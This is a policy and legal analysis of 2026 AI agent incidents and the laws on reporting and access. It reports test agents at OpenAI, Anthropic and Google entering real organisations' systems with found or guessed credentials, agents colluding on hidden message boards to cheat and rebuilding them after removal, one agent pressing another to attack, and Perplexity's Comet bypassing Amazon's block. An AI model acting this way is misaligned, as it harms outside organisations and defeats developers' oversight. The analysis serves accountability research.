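Google's case also came out of a cybersecurity test. A Gemini model entered the systems of three real companies using information it found online and login details it guessed, which it treated as part of the exercise. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that Google disclosed this on 18 September. It does not name the companies or cover who noticed the intrusions, when Google told the companies, or what they lost.

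Anthropic has described a very similar case in more detail. Its Claude models entered the systems of three organisations during exercises in which they were meant to break into a fictional network. According to Fox Business' *Anthropic says AI models accessed systems of 3 real organizations during testing*, a configuration error had left the models connected to the internet, although Anthropic had told them that they were in a closed simulation. Neither Anthropic nor the organisations noticed at the time. GovTech's *Anthropic Discloses Three Unauthorized AI Cyber Intrusions* reports that the company found the intrusions only after OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to review about 141,000 test runs. The consequences included access to production data and a compromised company network.

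These models treated real companies as part of a game. At Hugging Face, by contrast, one agent wrote in its reasoning that the attack was "arguably unauthorized", and others expressed similar doubts. The difference matters mainly to the developer, which would correct a setting in the first case and retrain a model in the second. The organisation whose computers the agents entered has to change the same passwords in both cases.

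### One incident or thousands

METR and Redwood found that about 1,200 agents, each in a separate sandbox, used the unsanctioned message board between 7 and 13 July to help one another cheat. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, which described many thousands of individual actions in a statement quoted by Scientific American. The same events can therefore be counted as one break-in, 41 servers, about 700 agents or many thousands of actions. They involve at least five institutions if the accounts at other services are included. A regulator interested in causes would probably want a single file covering all the events, but each institution would want its own because it needs to know which of its accounts and records the agents touched.

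The start of the incident is also hard to date. METR and Redwood examined 7 to 13 July because OpenAI had defined the incident as that period. But agents had been using message boards since May, and their attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure continued after 13 July. OpenAI's records also show agents using Hugging Face users' exposed credentials in May. On 13 May one agent used a credential to look for a missing file, and on 26 May other agents used six to set up a repository and a small application on the site.

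OpenAI keeps the events of 26 May separate because they came from an unrelated research project and it has no evidence of a connection. That is reasonable for an investigation into causes, but from Hugging Face's perspective, one company's agents had used its customers' credentials three times in two months.

It is also hard to say which agent was responsible, because the agents built on one another's work. One found Hugging Face credentials and later devised a way to make the site disclose files. Within hours, hundreds of others were using that method. OpenAI describes an agent that paused because the task did not call for "unauthorized real infrastructure harm". Another agent then wrote "GO" on the message board and set a six-minute deadline. If the agent that paused had gone ahead, a log of its actions would have recorded the intrusion under its name but not the message that prompted it.

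This may not matter much for legal responsibility here, because all 700 agents were OpenAI's. But the case is unusually easy. If the 1,200 agents had been working for 1,200 different customers and had met on a public website instead of inside one company's test, each customer could say that its own agent had only shared a password or followed another agent's suggestion. The institution would then have to reconstruct the whole conversation to find out who owed it an explanation.

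### Models that were never for sale

The EU's AI Act regulates products, and most of its duties assume that a company has placed a model on the market or put a system into service. This works reasonably well for a product that can harm outsiders only after someone buys it, but an agent can reach another organisation's server during testing, before it has any buyers.

The model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack is an extreme example. In July, OpenAI called it a "pre-release" model, which suggests a product on its way to customers, but the August report describes it as an internal research prototype that the company never intended to release.

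Küsters argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the case probably falls outside the Act's provisions on incidents. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. The duties in Article 55(1)(c), which include reporting, apply to providers of models already on the market. He considers this gap structural because the most demanding tests of a model's abilities normally take place before its release. He sees aviation as a better example to follow, since its independent accident investigators cover test flights as well as certified aircraft.

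The European Commission takes a broader view of its powers. It told Soares that providers of advanced models must assess and reduce systemic risks from the start of a model's main training run until its retirement. It has also acknowledged that OpenAI failed to file a required report on RubyGems, which is hard to reconcile with Küsters' reading.

Other experts disagree about what the AI Office could do in such a case. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, thinks the office has the powers it needs but lacks political backing, money and technical staff. But the last power he lists is restricting or recalling models "placed on the EU market". Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, sees no consensus on how the powers apply to a model that has not been released. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin considers market restrictions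 among the Act's strongest tools, but points out that a provider can respond by shutting down one model and continuing with another.

The Commission's argument is strongest for a model that eventually goes on sale, because its provider can hardly claim that the risks of training it concerned no one else. It is weaker for a prototype that will never be sold. The Hugging Face attack involved both kinds of model. METR and Redwood attribute roughly 5% of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol and most of the rest to the prototype. If GPT-5.6 Sol was on the European market at the time of the attack, a strict reading of the Act would cover its share of the activity and exempt the prototype's.

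Even on the Commission's reading, the remedies are poorly suited to this case. The prototype was never on the market, so withdrawing it would not have helped Hugging Face, and OpenAI had already quarantined it. Pandit suggests that regulators might instead restrict a model's internet access until its developer has fixed the safety problem. That would have helped, because it applies to how the test is run. He also suggests that regulators check whether companies keep their promises under the Code of Practice. OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed the Code, which commits them to reassess their risks after a serious incident.

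A rule about actions would not depend on whether anybody can buy the model, because an agent that enters a server without permission affects the server's owner the same way in both cases.

### The objection to "rogue" agents

As is usual, this section has so far said that agents found credentials and broke in. *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) objects to the thinking behind this wording. It argues that a model has no intent of its own and that its outputs result from human processes and decisions. On this view, an inquiry that begins with why the model misbehaved accepts the company's preferred account, that something new and unforeseeable happened. The paper proposes beginning with management and treating the case as a conventional failure of safeguards, for which a company can be held accountable in the ordinary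 way.

Their main evidence is a sequence of 64 days, which they put together largely from OpenAI's own disclosures:

| Date (2026) | What OpenAI's staff saw | What the company did |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | An agent using a message board, and forbidden internet access | Let the work continue |
| 27 June | A security alert, which responders traced to test agents using a message board | Advised that stopping the test was unnecessary |
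| 5–7 July | Agents with administrator-level control of an internal service | Made partial repairs and resumed testing |
| 19–20 July | A further alert, then the link to Hugging Face | Began containment and told Hugging Face |
| 23–29 July | A last copy of the model still running on 29 July | Shut down the research models, then stopped training |

The first three rows matter most because the break-in at Hugging Face began on the 45th day, and stopping the tests on any of those three dates would very probably have prevented it. OpenAI's technical report also shows a failure of communication between staff and leaders that makes the company look worse than the list does. The staff who responded on 27 June had connected the alert to the message board, but the leaders who handled the July compromise did not understand that the board existed or why it mattered. OpenAI concedes that some early signals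 could have led to a faster response.

Nguyen and colleagues mistakenly attach the figure of 1,200 agents to the alert of 27 June, though this does not affect their argument. METR and Redwood counted those agents between 7 and 13 July.

They are less convincing when they write that there is no evidence that the agents could not be controlled. OpenAI cleared the message board and closed the weaknesses it knew about, but the agents had built a new board by 8 July. Stopping the run would have controlled them, so the claim is true if control means being able to end the test, but doubtful if it means being able to continue the test safely. Judging the decision to resume on 7 July requires knowing whether OpenAI could continue safely, which can only be learned by studying the agents' behaviour.

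METR would make that study central. According to The Decoder, it wants investigators to ask which "motives" drove an agent's misbehaviour and how training and deployment produced them. This inquiry overlaps with the one Nguyen and colleagues recommend, although the two sound like opposites. OpenAI found that attempts to probe its systems had become more frequent during a training run that contributed to the prototype, and that the training had then reinforced them. People designed that training, so an investigator who asked where the agents' persistence came from would also arrive at management, if the inquiry were allowed to go that far.

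METR and Redwood's agreement with OpenAI limited their inquiry to the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration. It did not cover the effectiveness of the safeguards, the extent of the break-in or the quality of OpenAI's own investigation. The independent evidence is therefore stronger on the agents than on the company, which is close to the result Nguyen and colleagues fear.

Their objection also creates a difficulty for anyone who wants to analyse harms one action at a time. A regulator who examined every entry into Hugging Face's servers would find many wrongful actions but could still miss the decision to resume testing on 7 July. No agent made that decision, so it would not appear in any log of agents' actions. Nor would the logs show that OpenAI knew about the Medicare breach for a month without reporting it to Services Australia. A rule that covered only agents' actions would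 tend to excuse the people who had the best chance to prevent the harm.

But an inquiry into management cannot replace a record of what the agents did. In August, Services Australia needed to know which files the agent had opened and whether it had left anything behind. The agency could not have learned what to repair from a finding that OpenAI had governed its research badly. One record can serve both purposes if it lists, for each action, the test it belonged to, the safeguards that were off, and the person who approved the test or allowed it to continue. If the log named only the agents, Hugging Face could identify 700 of them but would not know which people to question.

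The objection is weaker outside the laboratory. OpenAI could watch its agents and had several chances to stop them. Anthropic had warned in general terms that the model in the fitness-class case might take risky steps without asking, but nothing in the accounts suggests that anyone at the company was watching Bird's assistant or could have stopped it.

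## Who must report an agent incident, and to whom

OpenAI had documented its agent's breach of the Medicare portal by 12 August 2026 and wrote to Services Australia on 10 September. Neither the EU's AI Act nor California's SB 53 would have required it to write to the agency. Both laws require reports to a public authority, and only when the harm is grave. Such duties are also new. As of July 2025, China and the EU were the only jurisdictions with mandatory incident reporting for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025).

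### High-risk systems

Under Article 73 of the AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must report any serious incident to the market surveillance authority of the member state where it occurred. The Act's definition, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents*, covers an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to a person's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

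Every later step in the procedure depends on whether an incident is "serious", and *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act*, an early legal analysis, already raised the question of how anyone could apply that term uniformly. The Commission's draft guidance gives some help. Taylor Wessing (2025) reports that its test for property damage considers how significant the property is and whether the damage is permanent. This test suits a collapsed bridge better than a deleted database, because an organisation that restores the database from a backup may lose a week of work without suffering any permanent damage.

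According to the European Commission's *Article 73* page, a provider must report an incident as soon as it has established a causal link to its system, or a reasonable likelihood of one. It must do so no later than 15 days after it or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident. The limit is ten days for a death and two days for a widespread infringement or a disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider may send an incomplete report first. It must then investigate and correct the problem. Until it has told the authorities, it must not alter the system in a way that could obscure the causes.

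The national authority must notify the Commission of the incident. It must also inform the national bodies that protect fundamental rights if the incident concerns those rights. When one company makes both the model and the system, the report goes to the AI Office, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains. But Article 73 does not require anyone to tell the organisation whose systems the agent acted in.

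*Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) lists the Commission's aims as detecting risks early, ensuring accountability, enabling quick action and building public trust. An authority can pursue all of these without contacting the victim. It also makes sense to report to the authority first, because it can compare reports from many providers and keep a weakness secret until it is repaired. But neither reason justifies leaving the victim uninformed for long, since the victim often has to make the repair.

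Under Article 73, if the provider of an Annex III system already has equivalent reporting duties under another EU law, it has to report only fundamental-rights incidents under the AI Act. A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* (2025) notes an overlap with the financial sector's rules on digital resilience. This keeps a company from having to report the same event twice, but the authority that knows most about AI may then see less of what agents do in banks.

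These reports are not yet required because the Omnibus postponed the high-risk duties. According to Orrick, the duties start to apply to Annex III systems in December 2027, and a system already on the market by then must comply only if someone substantially modifies it later, though systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even without such changes.

### The most capable models

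The reporting duty already in force applies to providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk. Article 55(1)(c), reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55*, requires them to track, document and report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the AI Office "without undue delay". They report to national authorities only "as appropriate". The duty applies however the model is used, so it can cover a booking assistant that falls outside Article 73.

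The Act gives no number of days, but signatories of the voluntary Code of Practice promise a first report within two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* dates the official form to 4 November 2025. Filing it is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. That assurance matters because the company decides, at least at first, whether an event is serious enough to report.

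OpenAI reported the Hugging Face break-in to the AI Office. Legal scholars Bastians and Herbosch (2026) conclude in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the incident was reportable but that future ones may not be.

*AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) identifies the definition of "serious incident" as the main weakness in the case for a duty to report the Hugging Face attack. The attack killed and injured nobody, and it arguably did not disrupt critical infrastructure, infringe fundamental rights or seriously harm property. Under the Commission's guidelines, serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but the guidelines do not bind courts. The duty to report is therefore fairly secure if one accepts the Commission's reading, but much less secure on the wording of the statute alone.

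A similar attack could also escape the reporting duty if it involved only an unreleased model. Lawyers whom Constantin (2026) quotes in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* argue that the Act's research exemption covers testing. If only the unreleased prototype had attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI would have had a better argument for not reporting the attack, even though Hugging Face would have had just as much to clean up.

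OpenAI's handling of the RubyGems incident shows that the reporting threshold is open to interpretation. In Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, a Commission spokesperson says that the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but that the company had filed no formal report. Euractiv presents this as a failure to comply, but concedes that the law is not entirely clear about how severe an incident must be. OpenAI also did not report that its agents had turned a German-language website into a message board. Euractiv infers that the company may be interpreting the duty narrowly, since it reported only the worst event.

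That reading is defensible if only the four results in the statute count. RubyGems lost four days of registrations, and OpenAI said it could not confirm the allegation that its agents had tried to exploit security flaws. On the Commission's broader reading, the case for a report is strong because agents had run code on someone else's servers. But OpenAI could report only what it had recognised, and the packages were public for four months before outsiders traced them to OpenAI.

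A report can lead to further investigation. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes a Commission investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic. Constantin writes that the two companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but that the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information. The office has had enforcement powers only since 2 August 2026, and its first requests cover the models' security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of their use. Uuk (2026) writes in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission was still questioning the two companies in late November.

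### California's threshold

California's SB 53 requires developers of frontier models to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours. From the beginning of 2027, New York and Illinois will allow 72 hours for reporting, but Fischer and Presta note that both states define a critical safety incident in essentially the same way as California.

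The definition is narrow. It covers death or injury caused by loss of control over a model, or by tampering with or theft of its weights (the numbers that make it work). It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. It also applies when a model deceives its own developer in a way that materially increases such a risk, except in a test designed to provoke deception.

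According to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, state officials said that the Hugging Face incident did not meet the threshold. Fischer and Presta find that no breakout so far has clearly met it. Even a wider definition would have done little for Services Australia, because the report would have gone to California. If the Medicare breach had counted, that report would have been due by 27 August, two weeks before OpenAI emailed the agency.

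GovAI, a research organisation, wants mandatory reports to include near misses and incidents during training, testing and internal use, and it wants independent investigations of the worst cases. These changes would probably have brought the Hugging Face, RubyGems and Medicare incidents within the rules, and regulators might have seen the pattern by early summer. But the AI Office, which has few staff, would receive more reports and would need some way of separating an agent that nearly deleted a hospital's records from one that tried an old password. None of GovAI's seven recommendations would require a developer to notify the organisation whose systems its agent had entered, because the brief is mainly about how the industry learns from failure.

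### Tracing the harm to a system

These duties depend on somebody being able to connect the harm to a particular model or system. A crashed delivery robot has its maker's name on it, but nothing comparable identifies an agent that has deleted a record. An organisation that finds a record missing will probably suspect a criminal, a careless employee or a fault in its own software before it suspects an AI agent.

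Article 73 makes some allowance for this, because a reasonable likelihood of a causal link is enough and the harm may be indirect. But the outer deadline of 15 days runs from when the provider or deployer, not the victim, becomes aware of the incident. RubyGems' security team publicly described an attack on 12 May. Had Article 73 applied, that announcement would have started the 15 days only if OpenAI had learned of it and recognised a serious incident.

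According to Taylor Wessing, the deadlines in the draft guidance begin once a provider both knows of a potentially serious incident and has found a link, or a reasonable likelihood of one. On this reading, a provider that learned of a break-in from the news could delay its report further by putting off a search of its own records. The wording of the article is stricter, since it sets the 15-day limit "in any event".

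Companies that search their past runs for incidents take on more work and embarrassment than those that don't. OpenAI found the Medicare breach, and Anthropic its three intrusions, only by reviewing past runs. If they hadn't looked, they would have had nothing to report. GovAI's proposed remedies include rules on which data developers must preserve and a trial of safe harbours to protect developers that report early and candidly. A safe harbour is worth trying because it could make companies less reluctant to search, provided it does not shield the company from the organisation it has harmed.

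The search is harder when several companies are involved, because the people who could recognise a model's recurring behaviour may know nothing about the task. Article 26(5) of the Act partly addresses this by requiring a deployer to inform the provider when the deployer has reason to think that a high-risk system poses a risk. Agent Liability EU's anonymous *EU AI Act Article 73 serious incident reporting deployer guide* summarises this as an immediate duty on all deployers. But a private user is not a deployer, and an outside institution has no similar channel to the provider, even if it correctly guesses which company to contact.

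### What the institution must report

The victim also has reporting duties, often with shorter deadlines. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, an organisation that controls personal data must notify its data protection authority of a breach within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights at risk. If the risk is high, it must also tell the people affected. A breach can be the theft, unlawful loss or unlawful alteration of data. The gym in Lisbon might therefore have had a breach when the agent removed a member from the waiting list, although the risk was probably too low to require more than an internal record.

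The EU's network-security directive, NIS2, applies to many medium-sized and large organisations in sectors such as energy, health and digital infrastructure, and to parts of government. After a significant incident, these bodies must send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and normally a final report within a month. The early warning must state whether they suspect an unlawful or malicious act, which is hard to answer when an agent caused the incident while attempting a harmless task, such as downloading a council's meeting agenda.

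Under these laws, the duty to report depends on an incident's effect, so an organisation can report without knowing who or what caused it. A hospital whose records disappear must act whether a thief, an employee or an agent deleted them. This is an advantage over the AI rules, and it supports the view that existing law already covers much of this area. Agent Liability EU notes that the AI Act's own reporting duty applies in addition to this one.

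The institution has to report an event it may not understand, while the company that could explain it has no matching duty to help. Data protection law requires a company that processes data for a client to tell that client about a breach, but the institution has no such relationship with the company behind an uninvited agent. The data protection authority may therefore receive a report of an unknown intruder, while the AI Office receives a report of the same event as a model exceeding its instructions. If the provider reports a breach of fundamental rights under Article 73, the market surveillance authority has a duty to inform other bodies, which may lead them to connect the two reports. Otherwise, the reports will be connected only if someone notices that they are similar.

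### Who knows what after one act

Suppose in 2028 a recruitment agency in Lyon runs an agent that screens job applicants, which makes the system high-risk. One company supplied the model and another built the system. The agent finds a password online, logs in to a university's careers portal and deletes 40 graduates' profiles, which it mistakes for duplicates.

| Party | What it can probably see | What it probably cannot see | Whom it may have to tell |
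|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | The text its model received and produced, if it runs the model and keeps records | Whether the deletions took effect | The AI Office, if the model has systemic risk and the incident is serious |
| System provider | The design and its known faults | The agency's instructions and the portal's records | The market surveillance authority, if the incident is serious |
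| Recruitment agency (deployer) | The task, the permissions and the agent's list of steps | Whose profiles disappeared, and whether the university has a backup | The system provider |
| University (outside institution) | The login, the deletions and the names of the graduates | That an agent was responsible, and whose it was | The data protection authority, and possibly the graduates and the network-security authority |
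| Graduates | A missing profile | Nearly everything else | Nobody |

The agency and the university together hold most of the evidence, but under these rules neither has to tell the other about the incident. The agency may not realise that anything went wrong, because its agent will have recorded the deletions as a completed step. The university may have a perfect record of the login and still blame a student whose password somebody had posted online. Logs and agent identifiers could link the two records if the parties kept them and had a reason to share them.

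The system provider has the main duty to report but perhaps the least direct evidence of what happened. It also has to decide whether deleting 40 profiles is serious. It probably isn't if the university restores them the same afternoon. If several graduates lost an interview because of the deletions, the deletions may have infringed a right that EU law protects, but only the graduates would know about the interviews.

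### What companies tell investors

Providers send their Article 73 reports to authorities, not to the public. An institution that wants to know how a company's agents have failed must therefore rely largely on what the company chooses to publish. Google waited nearly two months to disclose that Gemini had entered three companies' systems, and Fischer and Presta write that it disclosed this only when the *Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

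Securities law is another possible source of a duty to report. Companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) must disclose risks that a reasonable investor would consider important, and may be liable for misleading statements. Allmendinger and colleagues note that the share of large US companies in the S&P 500 telling investors that AI was a material risk rose from 12% in 2023 to 72% in 2025. They tested whether such disclosures cover the harms that AI systems actually cause.

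They collected 9,001 incidents from three public databases and 18,229 filings by 328 companies that had provided or deployed the systems involved. Two language models sorted both sets into the same 24 types of risk, and human coders checked samples. For each incident, they then checked whether the company had disclosed that type of risk beforehand, and whether it disclosed the risk in its next periodic filing or reported the incident separately. Filings from both before and after the incident existed in 1,901 cases.

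In 950 of these, or half, the company never disclosed the type of risk involved. It disclosed the risk both before and after the incident in 845, only after in 99, and only before in seven. Filings disclosed the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures, which include errors and attacks, but for only 2% of social system harms, such as damage to democratic processes or the supply of reliable information. Companies reported fewer than 2% of incidents themselves. Allmendinger and colleagues conclude that the filings record risks to the company and omit many harms to other people. They suggest that authorities could make investors care about those harms by holding companies accountable for them.

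The result does not depend much on how finely the risks are divided. With seven broad groups instead of 24 types, the share that companies never disclosed was still 42%. It was 26% even when any mention of any AI harm counted as a match.

The study is less informative about agents. Many break-ins would count as system failures, which have a match rate of 67%, but a match requires only that the company mentioned the same kind of risk. Almost half of the valid matches rest on a general sentence about the company's AI as a whole. For example, Meta's annual report of January 2026 warned of "prompt injection, errors, and other issues related to AI agents", which is classed in the study as disclosure of a security vulnerability. If an agent had entered a university's portal, the university could learn very little from such a sentence.

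The coding also has no label for agents, so the study cannot be used to calculate a disclosure rate for agents or compare them with chatbots. It counts each incident once, however many actions it involved. The matched sample excludes private users and open-source projects that file nothing with the SEC. The study covers incidents only up to 6 September 2026, five days before researchers published the evidence that tied the RubyGems packages to OpenAI.

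## Shopping, payment and trading agents: permission to enter and permission to transact

Reporting duties apply only after an agent has done harm. An institution may prefer to keep the agent out, as Amazon has been trying to do in court since November 2025. Unlike RubyGems, Amazon knew whose agent was coming and had refused it in advance. Keeping it out was difficult because Amazon's own customers were sending it.

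An agent that has a shop's permission to enter can still order the wrong item or pay the wrong person. Payment law, which is much older than AI agents, largely determines who bears that loss.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

The AI company Perplexity makes Comet, a web browser that runs on the user's computer and has an optional agent called the Assistant. When a user asks for a product, the browser fetches a page from Amazon in the usual way. The Assistant sends a screenshot of the page to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions on how to navigate the site. Perplexity's servers therefore never contact Amazon's servers directly, and the outcome of the appeal depended on this detail.

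Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive before the Comet browser's release, and told the company again afterwards, that Perplexity's agents could not enter its store. Browsers identify themselves to websites with a line of text called a user-agent string. Perplexity decided not to use a string that would reveal an active agent, because Amazon could then have blocked it. PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace* reports that, according to the complaint, Amazon put up a technical barrier on 19 August 2025 and Perplexity released a version of Comet that bypassed it within 24 hours. The parties dispute whether Perplexity knowingly altered the string.

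Besides complaining about concealment, Amazon (2025) objected in a letter of 31 October that Perplexity's terms allowed it to collect passwords and payment details while disclaiming responsibility for their security. Amazon also argued that the agent made shopping worse, for example by not offering to add a product to a delivery already on its way.

Amazon sued the following month under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US law against hacking, and a similar California law. On 9 March 2026 a district court granted a preliminary injunction, an order that would have kept the Assistant out of customers' accounts while the case continued. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), the court's main reason was that Amazon had not authorised the access, and its customers' permission could not substitute for Amazon's.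 The appeals court suspended the order before it took effect, as Bloomberg Law reported in *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

On 4 August a panel of the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, threw out the injunction in an opinion by Judge Milan Smith, *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (Smith, 2026). To win under the relevant part of the CFAA, Amazon had to prove that Perplexity intentionally accessed a protected computer without authorisation or beyond its authorisation, that it thereby obtained information, and that the resulting losses came to at least $5,000 within a year. The panel decided only that Amazon was unlikely to prove access.

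Smith began with the wording of the statute, which punishes "whoever" accesses a protected computer. "Whoever" means a person or a company, and the Assistant is neither, so the court had to decide whether Perplexity had used the Assistant to access Amazon's computers. The Supreme Court has defined access as entering a computer system or part of one. Perplexity received screenshots and sent instructions, but the user's browser entered Amazon's computers. The panel concluded that the user had accessed the computers with the Assistant's help.

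Amazon's best precedent was a 2016 case in which Facebook sued Power Ventures, a company that caused messages to be sent on Facebook with its users' permission. The Ninth Circuit held Power liable for continuing after Facebook had told it to stop. Perplexity's conduct sounds very similar, but Smith did not treat the case as settling the question of access, because the Ninth Circuit had focused on authorisation and assumed that Power accessed Facebook's computers.

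The panel also relied on the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve real ambiguity in a criminal statute in the defendant's favour. The CFAA is mainly a criminal law, though companies can also sue under it. If Perplexity's conduct were a crime, customers who asked the Assistant to buy something might have aided it or conspired in it, and the panel doubted that Congress had intended that result.

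Amazon's evidence of harm did not help much. Amazon argued that the Assistant might not choose the best price or delivery method, which the panel found rather abstract. Its expert raised only one security risk that involved a shopping website, and that website was not Amazon's. On 18 August, Amazon asked the full court to rehear the case, according to FindLaw (2026). The court left the ruling in place on 10 September, as MediaPost reported in *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

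### What a retailer can still do

The ruling does not require Amazon to admit anyone, and a footnote preserves its ability to regulate access through its terms of service. Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026) notes that those terms already require agents to identify themselves and to stay on the public parts of the site. The terms bind Amazon's customers, though, so the most direct way to enforce them is to close a customer's account, which could lose Amazon sales. *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization* (Wu, 2026) finds nothing in the record to suggest that Amazon has closed anyone's account for using the Assistant.

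Claims against the agent's provider remain possible. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) mentions breach of contract, unfair competition and trespass to chattels (interference with someone else's movable property, here a server). Such claims can succeed when a CFAA claim fails. The data company hiQ, which collected public LinkedIn profiles, won a CFAA ruling against LinkedIn, but a lower court then found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement. The dispute ended with a $500,000 judgment and a permanent injunction against hiQ.

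Amazon has since moved in this direction. On the evening of 20 September it began to block Muse, Meta's new assistant, and the next day it filed an amended complaint against Perplexity. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) describes both steps as relying on contract law instead of hacking law. Customers who sent Muse to Amazon saw a notice that an unauthorised agent violated the conditions they had accepted. Meta had declined a request to remove Amazon from Muse. Amazon complains that Muse does not identify itself and appears to store customers' credentials. Meta said when it launched Muse that the agent can use a password from secure storage without seeing it.

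Muse also shows how narrow the August ruling is. According to PPC Land's *Meta puts an AI agent that buys things inside WhatsApp* (2026), Muse runs on its own virtual machine in the cloud and opens its own browser there, rather than on the customer's computer. Smith expressly left open whether a company might control an agent in such a way that the company itself accesses the server, and Ropes & Gray thinks an agent that contacts a website without going through the user's device may get a different result. If so, a customer who buys a kettle through Comet accesses Amazon personally, but if the customer buys it through Muse, Meta may be the one accessing Amazon, even though Amazon receives much the same order.

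Wu considers this an unstable basis for the law, since agents are moving from users' computers to providers' servers. He would ask on whose behalf the agent was acting. An agent that follows its user's directions would presumptively have the user's right to enter, wherever its software runs. The provider would be liable as an intruder only if it used the visit for its own purposes, such as a separate commercial project.

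This is a better test for an ordinary purchase, but it is much less helpful when the agent harms a third party by pursuing its user's goal too aggressively. The assistant in the fitness-class case was acting for Bird when it removed a stranger from the waiting list, and neither Anthropic nor Steinberger was pursuing a separate goal. Under Wu's test, the gym would have to argue about what Bird was entitled to do, even though Bird had not chosen to remove anyone.

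The law firm ZwillGen points out that the panel also did not decide whether Perplexity lacked authorisation or whether Amazon had proved its $5,000 of losses, and it did not rule out liability in tort. The law professor Eric Goldman, commenting on *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026), expects courts to look closely at how much each provider helps its users. At some undefined level of help, the provider would become the party that acted. He warns that this could produce inconsistent results and high legal costs. He also asks where the ruling leaves users, who may now be the only people a shop can pursue.

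The Ninth Circuit attributed the entry to the person using the agent at home, the one party that the EU's AI Act leaves without duties as a deployer. The two laws cover different matters in different places and do not contradict each other. But an institution that deals with both may find that the person legally responsible for the visit cannot inspect the agent and has no duty to monitor it.

### Open access and the right to refuse

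Senator Mark Warner of Virginia has proposed a right of entry that would replace much of this litigation. He published a discussion draft of the AI AGENT Act on 29 June 2026 and introduced the bill, S. 5051, on 21 July. It is pending before the Senate commerce committee.

The June text, *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (Senator Mark Warner's office, 2026), would apply to online platforms with more than 50 million US customers or subscribers in any month of the past year. Users could appoint a "custodial user agent" to shop, post or change settings for them on the same terms they would get themselves. Platforms would have to maintain an interface for such agents on fair and nondiscriminatory terms, but could charge reasonable fees for heavy use.

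An agent's provider would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) before using that interface. A platform could refuse an agent if its provider had not registered, if the agent had repeatedly facilitated fraud or malicious activity, or if its customer had withdrawn consent. The platform could also set security standards and exclude agents that failed them, but it would then have to report its reasons to the FTC and give the provider time to comply, provisionally 14 days. The platform could keep the agent out during that time, and the provider could appeal.

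The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) describes the plan as a separate door for agents. Comet instead enters through the customer's browser and looks like the customer, and the bill does not address agents that work that way.

The case for open access is that a shopper who may already search Amazon, compare prices and pay should not need Amazon's consent to use software for the same tasks. The Ninth Circuit thought that an injunction would "impair consumer choice". Tech Policy Press' *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation* (2026) adds that independent agents could help people find better deals and avoid dark patterns, which are designs that push customers into choices they would not otherwise make. A platform that profits from such designs has a reason to refuse agents that would protect its customers from them. Wu notes that Amazon has its own agent, "Buy for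 Me", which completes purchases on other retailers' websites. If every large platform could block its rivals' agents, its own agents could be blocked too.

Amazon replies that a business may choose its intermediaries. A spokesperson quoted by Constantin compared shopping agents with food delivery apps, which she said should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. The comparison is imperfect, because a restaurant may never deal directly with a delivery app's customers, whereas Amazon's shoppers have accounts with Amazon. But a retailer has to protect those accounts and answer customers' complaints when orders go wrong. Amazon's staff had also spent many hours developing tools to detect and block Comet. Goldman accepts that server operators need the power to refuse access so that they can resist hostile attacks, but expects them to claim more of that power than they need.

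Much of the disagreement comes from treating disclosure and refusal as one issue. Amazon's strongest complaint is that it could not tell when an agent was using a customer's account. Without knowing that, a shop cannot apply a lower spending limit or ask for an extra confirmation. Perplexity's strongest reason for hiding its agent was that Amazon would have blocked it once it was disclosed. Under Warner's bill, agents would identify themselves and large platforms could not reject them without stating a reason. That seems a sensible bargain for a company of Amazon's size. Smaller businesses would remain free to refuse agents but would get none of the bill's assurances about who was visiting.

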